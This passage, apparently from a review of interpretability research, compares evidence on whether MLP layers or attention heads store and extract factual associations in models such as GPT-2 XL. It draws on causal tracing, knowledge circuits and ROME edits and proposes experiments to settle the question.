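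Yan and Jia also blocked attention from the final token to the subject and measured how the MLP outputs at the final token changed. The MLPs then supported the answers less, so their contribution depends on what attention brings from the subject. Their causal tracing also showed the familiar MLP effect at the subject token in early layers and another at the final token in late layers. Yan and Jia caution that they cannot tell whether the late MLPs recall an answer or only amplify one already in the state. If the early MLPs at the subject had put a weak trace of "Shanghai" into China's state, and attention had carried it along with the name, the late MLPs would look the same as if they had recalled the answer themselves.

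Multilingual results complicate the question of whether heads or MLPs extract the answer, because the same model can use them in different proportions depending on the language of the prompt. Fierro and colleagues counted extraction events in XGLM and EuroLLM and found that MLPs perform much of the extraction. In most languages, MLPs often extracted the answer when no earlier attention layer had done so. For English prompts, attention dominated, as in GPT-2 XL. In mT5, the main source was the decoder's attention to the encoder.

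Chughtai and colleagues, by contrast, found that the final token's MLPs raise all answers of the right type about equally. Differences in models and tasks may explain the conflict. In the list task, every relevant answer is correct, so the test cannot easily distinguish an MLP that stores a country's cities from one that raises likely cities in general. Blocking the subject partly distinguishes them, because the output of an MLP that responds only to the relation would not change.

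### Do attention heads hold facts?

Severing shows that later MLPs are needed at the last subject token, not that they store the fact, so it leaves room for heads that hold facts of their own. Geva and colleagues looked for them by feeding a token's embedding directly through a head's matrix and ranking the output tokens:

$$G_{t,o} = e_o \cdot V e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of a token in the subject's name and $e_o$ is the embedding of a possible answer. A head's weights count as connecting the name to the right answer if that answer is among the ten highest values for any token of the name. Such a head was found for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the connections were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads contained hundreds of them.

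This test leaves out what earlier layers add to the subject's state, so it can miss connections that a head makes only for an enriched state. It also does not show that the model uses the connections it finds. To check how much the heads depend on enrichment, Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's current states in the attention input with its states from early layers. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%. A good part of the extraction therefore requires the work of the early and middle layers, and the rest may come from relation heads, from heads with their own subject-answer connections, or from both.

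An attention head can output a fact without storing it. One subject head that Chughtai and colleagues studied raises the logit of "basketball" for suitable subjects, but doesn't do this for any other sport. If the MLPs at "Jordan" have already encoded that the person plays basketball, the head only has to translate that into the word "basketball", which doesn't require storing a list of players. Cases like this support Meng and colleagues' account, in which attention moves information that the MLPs supplied.

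One of the heads that Lv and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small is harder to explain this way. When they gave it the bare embedding of a country, its weights still favoured some of the correct capitals. No MLP had acted on the embedding, so the head's weights and the embeddings must together encode the link between country and capital. However, the head was active mainly in prompts about countries, and a few famous capitals are weak evidence about the thousands of obscure facts in CounterFact. Lv and colleagues also describe the head as only partly implementing the function, since the country still outranks the capital after layer 9.

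If heads at the final token could turn a bare name into the answer for most facts, restoring an early state at the last subject token should recover the answer even with the MLPs there severed. In GPT-2 XL, this recovers almost nothing on average. But most names in CounterFact have several tokens, and the MLPs may be needed just to combine them into something a head can recognise. The average curve therefore rules out an account in which heads answer from the raw tokens, but it is compatible with one in which heads answer from a name whose tokens the MLPs have already combined.

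### Grammar and the split between the two sites

All these accounts assume that early MLPs and late attention have different roles. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues used the same tracing procedure in GPT-2 XL to test how general that division is. The split appeared in averages over facts but not in many single facts, and the averages also showed a weaker MLP effect at the late site. That late effect fits the later findings that MLPs at the final token contribute to the answer.

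The pattern changed for grammar. For agreement between a determiner and a noun ("those horses", not "that horses"), the division between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared. For agreement between subject and verb, the sites were less distinct, and the MLPs had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak at around layer 25.

One reason for the difference may be that grammatical prompts don't need a long stage of enrichment, since the word "those" already marks the plural, while "Space Needle" does not contain "Seattle". If so, the early MLP site is a feature of tasks that require the model to add information to a name. Its absence in grammar would then weaken any general claim that transformers retrieve information with MLPs and move it with attention, but not the evidence about facts.

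Niu and colleagues conclude more broadly that MLPs store patterns of which tokens go together, not knowledge. Part of their evidence comes from two MLP neurons in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. One responded to singular determiners and the other to plural ones. Switching off the plural neuron made plural determiners less likely, but also affected words such as "scattered", which tend to occur with plural nouns. In their tests, such edits changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form.

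They also edited GPT-2 XL with ROME so that it named Rome as the capital of Canada. When the prompt started with "Ottawa is the capital of", the edited model still continued with "Canada". They take this as a sign that ROME changes associations between tokens and leaves knowledge untouched. Chughtai and colleagues' account predicts the same failure for a different reason. A circuit that enriches the state at "Canada" and extracts a city works only in that direction, so the model needs a separate circuit to go from a city to a country. The failure would then occur whether the fact is stored in MLPs or in heads, so it is not evidence for or against either location.

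### Circuits that join both module types

Niu and colleagues ended by calling for studies of the whole path from prompt to answer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, took this approach in GPT-2 Medium and Large and in TinyLLaMA. They treated the input, every attention head, every MLP and the output as nodes in a graph, with a link wherever one node's output feeds another. They then removed links one at a time by setting the contribution to zero and scored the damage:

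$$S(e) = \log p_G(o) - \log p_{G \setminus e}(o)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the right answer with the current graph $G$, and the second is that log-probability with link $e$ removed. If the score was below a threshold, they discarded the link for good. The remaining links form the knowledge circuit for that type of fact.

In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than 10% of the links kept most of the model's ability. On facts used to build the circuits, the right answer was among their top ten predictions 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. On new facts, the circuits scored 47%, the full model 44% and random circuits of the same size 0%. Results varied widely by type of fact. The circuit for the colour inside a fruit scored 13% on new cases, against 93% for the full model, while the circuit for a landmark's country scored 36%, against 16%.

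The circuits that Yao and colleagues describe contain MLPs, as well as heads that carry information from the subject, read the relation, or do both. When the full model answered that the official language of France is French, the answer emerged after the MLP in layer 17. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model builds up the answer through many heads and MLPs, and that the search for a single store of facts is misguided. But their method tests whether a set of links is enough to produce the answer, and a circuit containing both heads and MLPs cannot show which of them holds the association between France and French.

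Yao and colleagues' results on edited models fit the severing result better than that conclusion suggests. After a ROME edit, the new information entered mainly at the edited MLP layer, and heads in later layers carried it to the final token. This is the route in Meng and colleagues' account, although an edited fact may take a different route from one learned in training. Yao and colleagues also found that when the model gave a false answer, the circuit either lacked an effective head to carry the information or had one that selected the wrong information. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) later used the same kind of circuit to study overshadowing, an error in which one piece of knowledge crowds out another. These studies treat the transfer to the final token as a separate point of failure, which measurements at the last subject token cannot detect.

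### Where the accounts conflict

| Step | What severing supports | What the other accounts find | Result that would help decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering the name, at the last subject token | Nothing, since the restored state already contains the name | Attention gathers it; zeroing attention there costs less than 30% of the attributes rate in GPT-2 XL | A clean run with damaged attention outputs at this token, scored by the answer's probability |
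| Enriching the subject's state, at the same token | Later MLPs are needed | Geva and colleagues agree; Fierro and colleagues find no early MLP site in XGLM | Severed MLPs in XGLM |
| Carrying the relation to the final token | Nothing, since the relation words are clean in every run | Attention carries it, usually before the subject | Not in dispute |
| Extracting the answer, at the final token | Nothing, since modules there stay free | Heads for Geva and colleagues, MLPs for Lv and colleagues, a sum of both for Chughtai and colleagues | Restoring the last subject token while freezing only the MLPs at the final token |
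| Connecting the subject with the answer | MLPs are needed, but may not hold the fact | Some heads have subject-answer pairs in their weights | Severed MLPs for subjects with a single token |

The test for extraction would reuse most of the severing procedure. The experimenter restores the state at "le" after, say, layer 25, and freezes the MLP outputs at "downtown" to their values from the corrupted run. Most of the recovery should survive if heads extract the answer, but it should collapse if they carry only the subject's name. The final-token severing that Sen Sharma and colleagues ran on Pythia and Mamba does not test this, because they restored the state at the final token. Here too, there is a serious risk of interference from the frozen outputs, which could lower the probability of "Seattle" even if the heads had extracted it. Comparing the score of "Seattle" with the scores of several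 other cities, and repeating the test with frozen outputs averaged over many prompts, would show how much of the loss comes from interference.

Countries and capitals are a good first test of where the connection lies, because many country names are single tokens and Lv and colleagues have already found a candidate head. The experimenter corrupts "France", restores its embedding and severs the MLPs at that token. Because the name is a single token, the MLPs are not needed to assemble it. If the model predicts "Paris" again, heads or MLPs at the final token can find the capital from the name alone. If it does not, the MLPs at "France" supply something that the modules at the final token need.

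Even then, a failure to recover "Paris" would not show whether the MLPs had added the capital itself or a better description of the country. A decoder trained on other subjects could help. Chughtai and colleagues cite work by Hernandez and colleagues that read facts out of enriched subject states with a linear map. If such a map is trained on the capitals of twenty countries and also works on twenty others, the map cannot be the source of the new capitals, so the states must contain them. If it works only on the countries in its training set, the fact may well enter later, through the weights of the heads or MLPs at the final token.
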